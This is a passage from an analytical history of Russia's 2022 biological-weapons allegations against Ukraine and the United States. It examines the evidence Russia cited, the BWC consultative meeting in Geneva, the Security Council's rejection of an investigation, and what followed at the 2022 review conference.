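The first articles about Ukraine appeared soon after those about Georgia. In October 2013 an online author attacked plans for a laboratory at Merefa, near Kharkiv, and claimed that it was part of a network for moving national pathogen collections to an American weapons programme. Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, a Bulgarian journalist and blogger, later published documents on Pentagon-funded research, and these documents reappeared in Russia's case in 2022. Zanders suggests that some of the documents may have come from an anti-plague station in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014.

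On 4 February 2022 the presidents of China and Russia voiced concern in a joint statement about biological weapons activities by the United States and its allies. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Its defence ministry claimed in a tweet on 6 March to have found evidence that Kyiv was hurriedly erasing the traces of a military biological programme financed by the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov set out the charges at a Moscow briefing on 10 March, and six days later Russia sent his slides and documents to all BWC states parties. The dossier eventually exceeded 300 pages. By the end of May, Russia had also raised the matter at the UN Security Council three times.

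Russia soon cited the accusation as a reason for the war. In a speech to BWC members that November, Kenneth Ward, who led the American delegation, quoted President Putin as saying on 16 March that components of biological weapons were being made in Ukraine and that this had forced Russia to act (Ward 2022, *Right of Reply*). Documents that Russian troops found after the invasion cannot have prompted the decision to invade, though Russia may have believed its older accusations. Whether the charges were true depends on what the documents contain.

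### The pathogen collection in Odessa

Russia's most concrete charge concerned the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odessa. It cited a report by inspectors from Ukraine's own health ministry, who had examined the institute's collection of microbes. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) stated that the institute held 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax. Russia argued that these quantities cast doubt on any peaceful purpose under Article I, since Ukraine had seen no mass outbreaks of either disease in recent years.

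The figures differ in the paper that Russia addressed to Ukraine. It lists 422 cholera strains, out of 654 strains in the national collection, and 497 cholera storage units. Russia also counted 596 items of viral material and asked why the institute held "more than two thousand storage units". All the storage units and viral items together total only 1,553. The total passes two thousand only if the 654 strains are added, and Russia did not say whether the storage units were tubes of those same strains, so it may have counted some of the material twice. The dates also conflict. Russia said the inspection took place on 27 and 28 December 2018, but the title it gave for the inspectors' report includes the date 8 February 2018.

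Russia did find signs of poor management. The inspectors wrote that the institute had no records of the actual condition of its strains. It also could not justify keeping many tubes of the same strain from different "passages" (successive rounds of growth). Only one of its three research studies in 2018, on tularaemia, had used the living collection. Some material came from Bioprom, a defunct factory in Odessa that had used it to make diagnostic or immunological products. In June 2002 the factory and the institute had agreed to form a commission to check this material and decide whether it was worth keeping, but nobody had done the work.

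Russia concluded from this that Ukraine had stockpiled pathogens without a lawful purpose. Neglect is a simpler explanation. An institute that inherits old tubes, never sorts them and seldom uses them will have poor records and more material than it needs. The number of tubes also does not show how much agent they contain, and health ministry inspectors would be unlikely to visit a secret weapons store and report on it.

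In Britain's reply, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022* (Liddle, 2022), Ambassador Aidan Liddle called the term "storage unit" ambiguous and misleading, a fair complaint given Russia's shifting figures. He said that Ukraine had had 32 incidents of anthrax infection between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. Scientists also keep strains to prepare for outbreaks elsewhere and for joint research with other countries, he said, so a country's need for strains does not depend only on its own recent cases.

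He also said that Ukraine could justify keeping the cultures whatever the size of the collection. That is too strong, because a large enough stock would need explaining, but he was right that nothing in Russia's figures suggests one.

Russia asked Ukraine what work the institute had done with pathogens between 2017 and 2019, why it lacked records and a justification for the duplicate tubes, and why Ukraine studied the diseases it did. The British reply covered the last question in general terms but did not explain the missing records, which only Ukraine could have explained.

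### Birds, bats and wild boar

Russia also objected to two projects on diseases in wild animals, which it called UP-4 and P-781. In its questions to the United States, it described them as studies of whether migratory birds and bats could spread dangerous infections. The pathogens included bird flu, Newcastle disease (a poultry disease), plague and coronaviruses. Russia argued that one could regard the animals as "delivery means", and said that the projects covered Ukrainian regions on the Russian border and even Russian territory.

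British experts examined the supporting documents and found much less than Russia had alleged. One was a preliminary proposal from a veterinary institute in Kharkiv to study how wild birds in Europe might transmit avian influenza. Another was a presentation slide about the risk of new infections from insect-eating bats in Ukraine and Georgia. Liddle said that scientists in many countries, including Russia, do similar studies. The United States told the meeting that its two bird projects gathered data for a long-term international effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization, to understand how avian influenza spreads.

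Anyone who studies how birds carry influenza must follow them across borders, so the geography is weak evidence of a weapons program. Migratory birds would also make a poor weapon, since nobody can choose where they land or stop them from infecting the attacker's own poultry. Knowledge of how a virus travels could help an attacker as well as a vet, but Russia cited no document in which anyone proposed to infect an animal and release it.

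Russia's complaint about wild boar had the same weakness. Project TAP-6 was a study of African and classical swine fever in boar, and Russia found it suspicious that scientists were working in regions bordering Russia and Belarus. Yet by Russia's own figures, African swine fever had cost it more than 47 billion roubles between 2008 and 2021, and more than 1.7 million pigs had been destroyed because of the disease in the last six of those years. Ukraine had an obvious reason to watch for the disease near that border. At the end of the same paper, Russia described TAP-6 as a study of glanders, which mainly affects horses, and asked why Ukraine was studying a disease it had never recorded.

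Russia did not accept the explanations. *U.S. Military Biological Activities* (2023), a set of briefing slides from the Russian Ministry of Defence, still listed the UP and TAP projects among the ministry's open questions.

### The destroyed samples

The tweet of 6 March was about an "emergency clean-up". In the first days of the war, Russia presented the destruction of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories as proof that Kyiv had something to hide. According to Zanders, however, the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples because shelling or untrained soldiers might otherwise release them.

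Russia returned to the subject in its Article IV paper, where it wrote of the emergency destruction of documents. It also cited Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, who had told a Senate committee on 8 March that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was worried about Russian forces seizing them. Russia suggested her concern might mean that secret programmes were under way. But any government would worry about an invading army seizing laboratories that held anthrax and cholera cultures, whatever the research was for.

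Destroying the samples was sensible, but it means nobody can now test whether they were ordinary field strains or something more sinister. In that paper, Russia asked states parties to give the destruction "special attention" but did not ask a specific question about it.

### The mosquito patent and the spraying drones

One of Russia's exhibits was US patent 8,967,029, granted in March 2015. The patent, Calvert (2015), *Toxic mosquito aerial release system*, describes a remote-controlled aircraft that carries a container for breeding and releasing mosquitoes. Russia quoted passages about infecting enemy soldiers, including a claim that suitable agents "could wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops". Russia argued that US law requires a complete description of an actual machine, so someone must have developed the container and could manufacture it at any time.

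The patent does not show that the device was built, because an inventor can describe a device in full without building it. A private trust, not the American government, holds the patent, and Russia did not cite any link between the inventor and the Ukrainian laboratories.

Russia also made a legal argument that did not depend on Ukraine. Article IV of the BWC requires states to prohibit and prevent banned activity within their territory, including by private persons. Russia asked, in effect, whether a state can meet that duty while its patent office grants patents on biological weapons. By Quinn's account, Russia's questions covered three such American patents. The United States replied that a patent does not permit its owner to make the invention and only lets the owner stop others from using it. It added that other parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties, including Russia,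 had issued similar patents, and suggested further talks on how to identify and handle such patent applications.

This was probably the most productive exchange in the dispute. The United States answered the charge that the patent breached the treaty, and by offering talks it conceded that governments could handle such applications better. Russia still considered the matter unanswered.

Russia also claimed that Ukraine had tried to obtain drones that could spray biological agents from tanks holding more than 20 litres. Its evidence was a letter about export controls from Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the Bayraktar drone. Liddle told the meeting that Baykar had said in the same letter that its drones could not do this. Russia said it had also recovered drones in Ukraine that had 30-litre tanks. According to Liddle, these drones had reached Ukraine under a Chinese investment scheme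 and appeared to be crop-sprayers from the Chinese company DJI. A crop-sprayer could in principle spread a pathogen, but so could the agricultural equipment of most countries.

### Secrecy and the 2005 agreement

In its broadest argument, which was about control, Russia objected that the 2005 agreement let American officials take part in all the work, allowed Ukrainian strains to go to the United States and kept results out of public view. Russia wrote in its general questions to the United States that Ukraine had to send copies of all strains and that information about the work was sensitive by default. In the Article IV paper, however, the Russian Foreign Ministry wrote that Ukraine had to send strains only on request and that the results "may" be restricted.

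Even on the stricter reading, Russia was describing opportunities for a breach. It argued that if the Americans asked for strains because they were unusually virulent or resistant to antibiotics, the agreement would create the legal conditions for unlawful stockpiling. Russia cited no case in which the Americans had done this.

Russia then asked why the two governments had centralised their pathogen collections and why they restricted information about the programme. The American delegation replied that Article X of the BWC encourages this kind of cooperation, which addressed the charge of illegality but did not explain the secrecy. Both practices have ordinary reasons, since dangerous cultures are easier to guard in one building than in several, and a published inventory might help a thief. But restricting results makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that research is peaceful, so the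 complaint about secrecy had some force.

Russia quoted memos in which officers from the Kherson office of Ukraine's security service warned that the programme might give foreign specialists access to Ukraine's strategic research. The officers also feared that someone might use the data to accuse Ukraine of helping to develop biological weapons on its territory, which is the accusation Russia was now using the memos to support. In the passages Russia quoted, the officers did not report any weapons work.

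Zanders found that many of the documents Russia described as captured and classified had been freely available for years on the websites of the American embassy in Kyiv and the Kyiv science centre, and that members of Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings. Russia also complained that the yearly American reports under the confidence-building measures left out work abroad, but Zanders notes that the United States mentions such projects in its separate reports on Article X. Ukraine had described its disease surveillance in four papers for a BWC meeting in July 2004.

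*Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing paper prepared for the consultative meeting, reports that neither the UN nor independent media or experts had found any sign of a non-peaceful purpose in Russia's evidence. Most of that evidence was authentic enough to discuss, but it did not support what Russia inferred from it.

### How the dispute reached Geneva

Russia made its accusations publicly for more than three months before it used the treaty's procedure. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine or the United States during that time. On 13 June 2022, Russia sent the United States an aide-memoire, an informal diplomatic paper, and asked for an answer within ten days.

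The United States replied on 23 June that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised to respond within 30 days of receiving them. It also complained that the paper contained no questions, only "assertions and mischaracterizations" of public documents, as Lentzos records in *Biological weapon allegations*. Russia rejected the request for new copies five days later and asked for a formal consultative meeting the next day. In its note to Britain, Russia said it had received no replies from the United States and Ukraine in bilateral consultations, according to The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022). It wanted the meeting held from 18 to 22 July.

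Neither government tried very hard. The Americans already knew the charges from months of briefings and UN debates, and could have answered most of them without new copies. Russia could have sent legible copies with almost no effort. If it had sent them on 28 June, the American answer would have been due by 28 July, four weeks before the formal meeting opened.

Liddle chaired an informal meeting on 27 July, within the 30-day limit. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after Russia's request and just within the 60-day limit. But this first session was brief and procedural, without interpreters, as the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2022), had announced in advance. The substantive discussion began on 5 September, after the 60 days had passed.

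States parties had never written detailed rules for consultative meetings, so they adopted the rules of their 2016 review conference. They chose György Molnár of Hungary as chairman. Hungary had presided over that conference, just as Britain, which chaired the 1997 meeting, had presided over the review conference before it. Zanders says this informal precedent helped to avoid a deadlock. The four vice-chairs came from Britain, Canada, China and Moldova.

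### The September session

Representatives of 89 states parties took part, eight more than the UN counted in 1997 but fewer than half the membership. Syria, which had signed but not ratified the treaty, also attended. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) outlines the proceedings. Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States replied that day and the next. On 7 September, 42 states parties and Syria made national statements, and the three governments could then respond. The following day was a UN holiday, but Russia and the United States took part in separate consultations. The meeting closed on 9 September.

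That gave the parties more time than Cuba and the United States had in 1997. The 2022 meeting also left a much better record. The 1997 proceedings were confidential, and the only officially available documents are a short procedural report and the chairman's follow-up letter. The 2022 sessions were also private, with no broadcast or summary records, but any participating state could have its statements and documents published as working papers. More than 70 are available, and the UN put them online during the exchanges.

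Outsiders can therefore compare Russia's claims with each other and with the replies, which is how we can see that Russia's figures for Odessa are confused. The papers don't show how the delegates behaved in the room or how well they answered questions on the spot. For that we have to rely on what participants said afterwards.

### Complaints about Russia's conduct

Zanders reports that Ukraine and the United States answered the concerns Russia had sent them in advance, but that the Russian delegation kept raising new ones, which exasperated most of the other participants, regardless of region. A senior diplomat told him that the proceedings were ugly and that Russia repeatedly interrupted speakers, especially when they mentioned the war. Another said that Russia had no interest in the answers and mainly wanted to justify the invasion. Zanders does not name these diplomats, and he has advised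 the Belgian and EU delegations at BWC meetings since 2009, so his account is somewhat one-sided. The published papers do confirm that Russia's charges ranged widely, from pig diseases in Ukraine to patents in the United States.

A more specific complaint concerned a draft closing statement. Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, was the first to make it publicly, four days after the meeting, in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022). He said that Russia had given selected delegations a proposed joint statement with its conclusions before Ukraine and the United States had begun their presentations. Ward repeated this in November. He said that his delegation learned of the draft on the first day, and that in it Russia had already concluded that the two countries had failed to answer its questions. Zanders also reports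 that Russia was collecting co-sponsors for such a statement on the first day of the September session.

Two of these three witnesses spoke for the accused government, and neither of their statements reproduces the draft. Diplomats often prepare closing texts early, and Russia could have argued that it already knew the American answers from the spring. But a state that calls a meeting to get answers cannot honestly call them inadequate before hearing them. If the account is right, Russia wanted the meeting mainly for the statement it could issue afterwards.

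### Who supported whom?

The meeting adopted its final report by consensus on 9 September. The report's main finding was that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. States parties welcomed the three governments' efforts to clarify their positions. Unlike in 1997, they did not ask for written comments afterwards, and nobody proposed bringing in another UN body. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not apply because Russia had not alleged an attack.

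Belarus then presented the joint statement, whose sponsors considered that questions remained unresolved and wanted some kind of follow-up. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022) lists eight sponsors: Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Syria was not a state party, and Zimbabwe does not appear in the list of participants in the advance version of the final report.

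Lentzos read the statements and sorted the governments by what they had actually said. Her count leaves the United States and Ukraine aside.

| Position | Number of states | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had breached the BWC | 1 | Russia |
| Supported the consultation and saw questions still to answer, without alleging a breach | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran |
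| Rejected the charges | 42 | Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Supported the BWC and its procedures without taking a side | 12 | Chile, South Africa |
| Attended but published no view | 25 | Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |

The eight states with partial sympathy for Russia differ slightly from the eight sponsors because Lentzos includes Iran, which did not sign the joint statement, and lists Russia separately. Littlewood and Lentzos (2022) write in *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* that more than five times as many states rejected the charges as gave Russia limited support.

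Russia and the United States each counted the delegations' positions in a way that favoured its own side. The Russian Ministry of Defence later presented a tally of 43 delegations, with 21 against Russia and 22 in favour or abstaining, although the final report records no vote on the charges. The total matches the 42 states parties, plus Syria, that made national statements. The tally counts the Czech Republic as one delegation, although it spoke for 35 states, and groups neutral governments with Russia's supporters. Price claimed that "over 35 of the 42 countries that spoke" had noted the importance of American cooperation with Ukraine. That may be accurate, but a government could praise such work without rejecting Russia's charges, and Lentzos classes 12 governments as neutral.

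A majority does not prove that the charges were false, because many of the 42 governments were allies of the United States and most were arming or otherwise helping Ukraine. But some explained their reasoning. Norway said it had heard and read nothing that came close to substantiating the allegations. The Canadian delegation said in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting* (2022) that it had weighed the material from both sides before concluding that the work was lawful.

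The caution of Russia's friends is more informative, because they had good political reasons to endorse the accusation and none of them did. China went furthest, adding its own list of questions for the United States and supporting further action, perhaps through the Security Council, but it did not allege a breach. Syria, which Russia had defended for years in disputes over chemical weapons, praised the Russian presentation as professional and said that the other side had made no serious attempt to answer. Iran did little more than support Russia's right to call the meeting and ask the United States to be open. China and Vietnam had been similarly reluctant to endorse Cuba's charge in 1997.

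It is less clear why other governments took no position on the charges. Iraq and Jordan published no view, even though they had joined the United States and Ukraine in a statement praising threat reduction work only a week before the session. They may have wanted to avoid offending Russia. Several of the 12 uncommitted governments argued that the BWC needed a way to verify compliance, and Chile and South Africa hinted that Russia was misusing Article V.

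The parties also disagreed about whether the consultation was over. Liddle said on 7 September that the process had served its purpose and that no cause for concern remained, and the United States later called it "completed and closed". Konstantin Vorontsov, the head of the Russian delegation, said that most of Russia's claims had gone unanswered. He wanted the consultations to continue and called for an investigation using every instrument in the treaty, including Article VI.

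## What happened when Russia took its complaint to the Security Council?

On 24 October 2022, six weeks after the Geneva meeting closed, Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI of the BWC. It asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission to investigate Ukraine and the United States. The Council rejected the proposal on 2 November, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Council members had no agreed standard of evidence or method of investigation, so they had to argue about the rules and Russia's charges at the same time.

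### The Council meetings of spring 2022

Russia had already raised its charges at three formal Council meetings that spring, on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Zanders's chronology dates the first meeting to 13 March, but that was a Sunday, and the UN's own record of the meeting is dated 11 March.

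At the first meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that scientists in a network of at least 30 laboratories were trying to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. The United States denied this. China took the charges seriously, as did Gabon, Ghana and Kenya to a lesser extent. Albania, France and the United States feared that Russia was preparing a pretext for using biological or chemical weapons itself. On 13 May Nebenzia told the Council that the laboratories were a real threat to Russia and cited this as a justification for the war. The Council took no decision at any of these meetings.

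### A file of 309 pages

Russia made its complaint in a letter from Nebenzia to the Council's president. Zanders describes it in *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a post from his own website that the blog Arms Control Law republished. With its attachments, the letter was 309 pages long. One annex contained Russia's questions to Ukraine and the United States, with links to its working papers from Geneva, and the other was a draft resolution. The attachments also included everything Russia had shown at its press conferences and at the earlier Council meetings.

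Russia wrote that it had supplied "all possible evidence", as Article VI requires. But other governments had already seen most of it, including the papers on the Odessa collection, the wildlife studies and the mosquito patent. France's ambassador told the Council that Russia had made clear it had nothing new. Norway's delegate said her government had reviewed the annexes and found mainly Russia's own assertions, interpretations and conclusions.

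Zanders also objects to how Russia obtained some of its documents. Russia says it found them in laboratories, which it had reached by invading Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter. This is a good reason not to reward Russia for the search, but it doesn't affect whether the documents are genuine or what they prove.

### What the draft resolution would have done

The draft, numbered S/2022/821, began with the importance of the BWC and the duty of its members to carry it out. It recalled that Article VI obliges states parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), the draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate Russia's complaint. The commission would have reported to the Council, with recommendations, by 30 November.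 The states parties to the BWC would have received the results at their review conference, due to run from 28 November to 16 December.

The last clause was a request for the UN Secretary-General and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, its small secretariat, to give the commission all necessary help "within their respective mandates". Neither had a mandate to investigate a suspected breach of this kind, so this probably meant little more than office support.

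Russia did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would reach decisions or what methods it would use. These gaps were serious because the BWC has no rules to fill them. Several Council members asked for a precise mandate and structure, since later investigations under Article VI might follow the same model. Russia held negotiations on 26 and 31 October, then put its text to the vote unchanged. Security Council Report adds that many members did not engage with the draft's content, so Russia was not solely responsible for the failure to improve it.

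### Twenty working days

The commission would have had 28 days between the vote on 2 November and its deadline, including 20 weekdays. If it had needed one week to agree on its methods and appoint staff, and another to write its report and settle the wording, it would have had ten working days left for the investigation. Russia said that the Pentagon had funded 30 laboratories in 14 towns and villages, so investigators would have had to cover three a day in a country at war. If the Council had adopted the draft when it first discussed the complaint, on 27 October, the commission would have gained only four more working days.

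In the Cuban case, Soutar's bureau spent almost sixteen weeks after the formal meeting collecting and considering written comments on one flight and one insect, and it still reached no conclusion. Mexico's delegate called Russia's timetable unrealistic and contrasted it with the Council's creation of a weapons inspectorate for Iraq in 1999, when members set out the inspectors' mandate in great detail.

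It isn't clear that Russia wanted anyone to visit the laboratories. Zanders found only one hint that it did, on 27 October, when Nebenzia spoke of "establishing and dispatching" a commission. Neither the letter nor the draft mentioned sending it anywhere. UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter the country, including the areas Russia occupied. A similar problem arose in 1988, when UN investigators could not visit the Iraqi town of Halabja after Iraq's chemical attack there, although Iranian forces controlled the area.

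At the October meeting, Ukraine's delegate repeated an offer to host independent international experts at its public health facilities. The United Nations reported that she also said Ukraine had repeatedly asked Russia about the location and condition of biological materials from laboratories in occupied areas, and had received no answer. Russia had held some of those laboratories for months. Zanders points out that nobody could have established a chain of custody (a record of who held each item and when) for anything Russia handed over, or ruled out tampering at the sites.

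The commission could realistically have done little more than read the documents and question the three governments, which 89 states parties had just spent a week doing in Geneva. But a report delivered on the deadline, 30 November, would have reached the review conference on its third day. Zanders suggests that Russia may have refused to negotiate a fuller mandate because the talks would have made it almost impossible to finish the report in time for the conference.

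### Judges in their own case

As Council members, Russia and the United States would both have sat on the commission. Ukraine was not on the Council in 2022, so it would have had no seat, although it was one of the two accused states and the laboratories were on its territory. Mexico's delegate objected that no state can be "judge and jury" of an independent commission and said that Russia should stay off it because it was a party to the war. He did not mention the United States, but the same principle should have excluded it too, since it was the main accused.

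It is hard to say what such a commission would have concluded, because it had no voting rule. If it had worked by consensus, Russia and the United States could each have blocked its findings, as they could in Geneva. If it had decided by majority, governments that had already taken sides in the war would have voted on a question about laboratory work.

Norway's delegate also called it "deeply problematic" that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Most BWC members could not have done this as easily, because they do not sit on the Council.

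### What the UN's disarmament office knew

Adedeji Ebo, deputy head of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, told the Council on 27 October that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Officials from the office had told the Council the same thing in the spring. Ebo said the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical or operational capacity to investigate, but that his office would support an investigation if the Council opened one.

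Russia's opponents relied on the first part of this statement. France's ambassador cited it as a reason to dismiss the charges. Mexico's ambassador argued that the office had repeatedly said it had no evidence, so the matter belonged at the review conference. Zanders believes the office's statements strongly influenced the other members.

Nebenzia relied on the second part. In March he had argued that the office depended on Ukraine's yearly reports under the confidence-building measures and could not check their accuracy. In October he ridiculed the idea that the United States would tell the UN about secret programmes in Ukraine.

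He was right about this. An office that cannot investigate would probably not know about a well-hidden programme like the Soviet one, so its statement is only weak evidence that none existed. But the office's inability to investigate did not support Russia's accusation either. Russia still had to show that there was something to investigate.

### The vote of 2 November

China and Russia voted for the draft, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The ten elected members abstained. A substantive draft needs nine votes in favour, so their abstentions would have defeated it even if all five permanent members had supported it. The official record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), contains the reasons nine of the ten gave.

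| Abstaining member | Main reasons given after the vote |
| --- | --- |
| Albania | Russia's claims were unsubstantiated |
| Brazil | The conditions for an investigation had not been met |
| Gabon | None given |
| Ghana | Article VI requires a "compelling prima facie case" |
| India | The states concerned should consult one another, and the BWC needs a verification protocol |
| Ireland | There was no credible evidence, and an investigation would not be useful |
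| Kenya | An investigation needs an impartial investigator whom all sides trust |
| Mexico | There was no credible evidence, and the commission was badly designed |
| Norway | A complaint made in bad faith would set a bad precedent |
| United Arab Emirates | Council members did not broadly agree on when and how to use Article VI |

These governments had very different views of Russia's charges. Ireland said that the complaint had "no validity", which was nearly the same position as that of the three Western members that voted against. On 27 October, Gabon had called for an impartial and independent inquiry, and Security Council Report thought that Gabon might vote in favour. Zanders reports that the ten had agreed in advance to abstain together to avoid appearing divided. Their joint abstention therefore does not show that they all doubted the accusation equally or that they were all neutral.

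Norway rejected the charges but abstained. It said it wanted to protect future complaints made in good faith and feared that this one would set a bad precedent for Article VI. Mexico was also willing for the Council to take up Article VI cases and said that the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss a complaint.

The Western permanent members gave harsher explanations. The United States said that Russia's draft rested on disinformation and bad faith, and that the US and Ukraine had refuted every allegation in Geneva. Britain said it was protecting the BWC from unfounded accusations, which could also damage peaceful cooperation in biology. France refused to let the Council become "a propaganda platform". According to Zanders, the three did not discuss the possible merits of a commission because they believed Russia would reject any finding it disliked. They may well have been right about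 Russia, but an investigation could still have informed undecided governments.

China argued that the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions in Geneva. It therefore considered the request for an investigation "reasonable and legitimate", and said a fair and transparent investigation would strengthen the BWC. As in Geneva, it did not claim that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty. The American ambassador overstated China's support when she said that nobody except China was "buying" Russia's lies.

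Zanders suggests that China also had its own interest. If later investigations followed Russia's model, China would have a seat on every commission, including one that investigated China. This is speculation, and China would have gained only a little, since it can already veto substantive resolutions.

India and Brazil saw the dispute mainly as a sign that the treaty needed inspectors. India abstained without judging the evidence. It wanted the states concerned to deal with the matter through consultation under the BWC, and it called for a legally binding protocol with a verification system that applied equally to everyone. It also warned against undermining peaceful biological work. Brazil asked for negotiations on a verification protocol to resume.

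### How much evidence is enough?

The members that asked for better evidence wanted different standards. Mexico wanted "credible evidence", and Ghana wanted a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to require an answer. Norway said that Russia had failed to show "probable cause", a term from criminal law. All three standards are easier to meet, and more sensible, than the finding of breach that Article VI appears to require.

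Ghana's position also shows how hard the threshold is to apply. Ghana abstained partly because Russia had not made a strong enough case, but it said that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle the nature of Ukraine's biological programmes. It did not say which institutions it meant, and the BWC has none that could make such an assessment.

Zanders also infers from the explanations that several elected members expected substantial new evidence from a state that complains to the Council after failing to persuade a consultative meeting. The speeches support this only in part. Albania told Russia to bring convincing information instead of repeating its claims, and Norway noted that the same accusations had already come up in Geneva. But none of the abstaining members said outright that old evidence could never be enough.

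In his November 2022 post, Zanders proposed that states parties adopt a formal rule that evidence cannot support an Article VI complaint if another formal body has already found it inconclusive or insufficient. The rule would have stopped Russia from submitting the same file again, but it could also stop an honest accuser. An accused state can block consensus at a consultative meeting, so that even good evidence counts as inconclusive. The accuser would then need new evidence to go to the Council.

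A narrower, safer rule could require the accuser to say which of its evidence is new and explain why the answers it received in Geneva were inadequate. Under the first requirement, Russia would have had to admit that it had little new to offer.

### Could a permanent member have vetoed the investigation?

After the vote, the Council's president announced that the draft had not been adopted, "having failed to obtain the required number of votes". Zanders takes this wording as a sign that the vote was procedural, because when a veto defeats a substantive draft, the president normally cites "the negative vote of a permanent member". The president did not use that phrase, even though France, Britain and the United States had all voted against the draft.

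A simpler explanation is that Russia's draft received only two of the nine votes it needed. Security Council Report had pointed out before the vote that a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft has those nine votes. The president would therefore have had no veto to announce either way, so we can't tell from his wording whether the vote was procedural or substantive.

Zanders's second argument is that the Council voted on a matter of organisation and never took up the substance. Russia had asked for a meeting to consider its draft resolution, which would have set up a commission and named its members. It had not asked the Council to consider the complaint itself, which is what Article VI provides for. Zanders says that diplomats from several elected members later agreed that the vote was not on a matter of substance, but that the legal experts of at least one permanent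 member did not.

The permanent member's lawyers probably had the better case, because the commission would only have investigated the complaint. Lawyers today generally treat a decision to investigate as substantive, in line with the sponsoring governments' 1945 statement.

Whether a decision to investigate is procedural would matter a great deal in a future case with more support. If it were procedural, nine members could open an inquiry into Russia, China or the United States, and the accused state could not veto it. By tradition, however, a permanent member can use what lawyers call a double veto, first on the preliminary decision about whether the matter is procedural and then on the proposal itself.

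### Should Russia and the United States have abstained?

Even if the vote was substantive, there is a good argument that Russia and the United States should both have abstained. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from substantive Council decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VI includes Article 34, which allows the Council to investigate any dispute that might endanger international peace. Russia's draft did not refer to Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace and coercive measures, and did not link the complaint to the war. The Council was therefore most likely acting under Chapter VI, in a dispute between Russia on one side and Ukraine and the United States on the other.

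The rule dates from the negotiations that created the UN. Britain and the United States wanted parties to abstain from voting on their own disputes, while the Soviet Union wanted no such limit on its veto. They compromised by requiring abstention only on decisions under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers peaceful settlement. Council members followed the rule in about a dozen instances between 1946 and 1960. Britain, for example, abstained in 1947 on its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged British warships. Since then members have mostly ignored the rule, often by claiming that the matter was a "situation" and not a "dispute", or that it did not fall under Chapter VI. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft that deplored its invasion of Ukraine, and only Norway remarked afterwards that Russia should have abstained.

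The rule is best seen as valid law that the Council does not enforce. Despite decades of disregard, governments have continued to invoke it, including Libya in 1992, Ukraine in 2016 and Germany in 2023. These repeated protests make it hard to argue that UN members have tacitly agreed to drop it.

Following the abstention rule in Article 27(3) would not have changed the outcome in November 2022. If Russia and the United States had abstained, China would have cast the only vote in favour, France and Britain would have voted against, and twelve members would have abstained. The United States could therefore have abstained without any risk of the resolution passing, cited Article 27(3) and challenged Russia to do the same. That might have started a useful debate about the rule. It would also have set a precedent that other states could use against the United States in later disputes.

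The Council probably could not force a permanent member to abstain. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. A permanent member could try to veto that determination too, which is known as a double veto. Some lawyers argue that the double veto cannot apply here because it would make the duty to abstain meaningless for permanent members, but the Council has never tested the point with a vote. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the rule should not count. Under that approach, the Council would have to declare a resolution adopted over a permanent member's negative vote, and the other permanent members would have to accept that the same could happen to them.

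Even if the Council enforced the rule, a permanent member allied with the accused state could veto an investigation, as France or Britain could have done for the United States, because the duty to abstain covers only the parties to a dispute. If an investigation did go ahead and found a breach, an accused permanent member could still veto sanctions, because the duty does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

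## What have the accusations done to the convention since 2022?

The ninth review conference opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022, less than four weeks after the Security Council rejected Russia's draft. The conference ended without a final declaration, the text in which states parties normally record how they understand each article of the BWC. Russia has kept repeating its charges at BWC and UN meetings, and in June 2026 the head of American intelligence published material that helped it do so.

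### A review conference without a declaration

Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that delegations went through the treaty article by article in a committee that met nearly a dozen times but could not reach consensus. They then failed to agree on a draft declaration at the last meeting. The conference's final document therefore has two parts instead of the usual three.

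This mattered especially for Articles V and VI, because earlier declarations had supplied most of their procedural rules. Governments had just found gaps in both procedures, and a new declaration would have been the usual place to fill them. The older agreements still stand, but states parties added nothing to them.

The accusation probably contributed to the failure. Russia and the accused governments disagreed about whether the consultation had ended, and a review of Article V could hardly avoid that disagreement. But the treaty had been in trouble for much longer. In October 2022 Australia had called the conference an "opportunity to break the stalemate of the last two decades".

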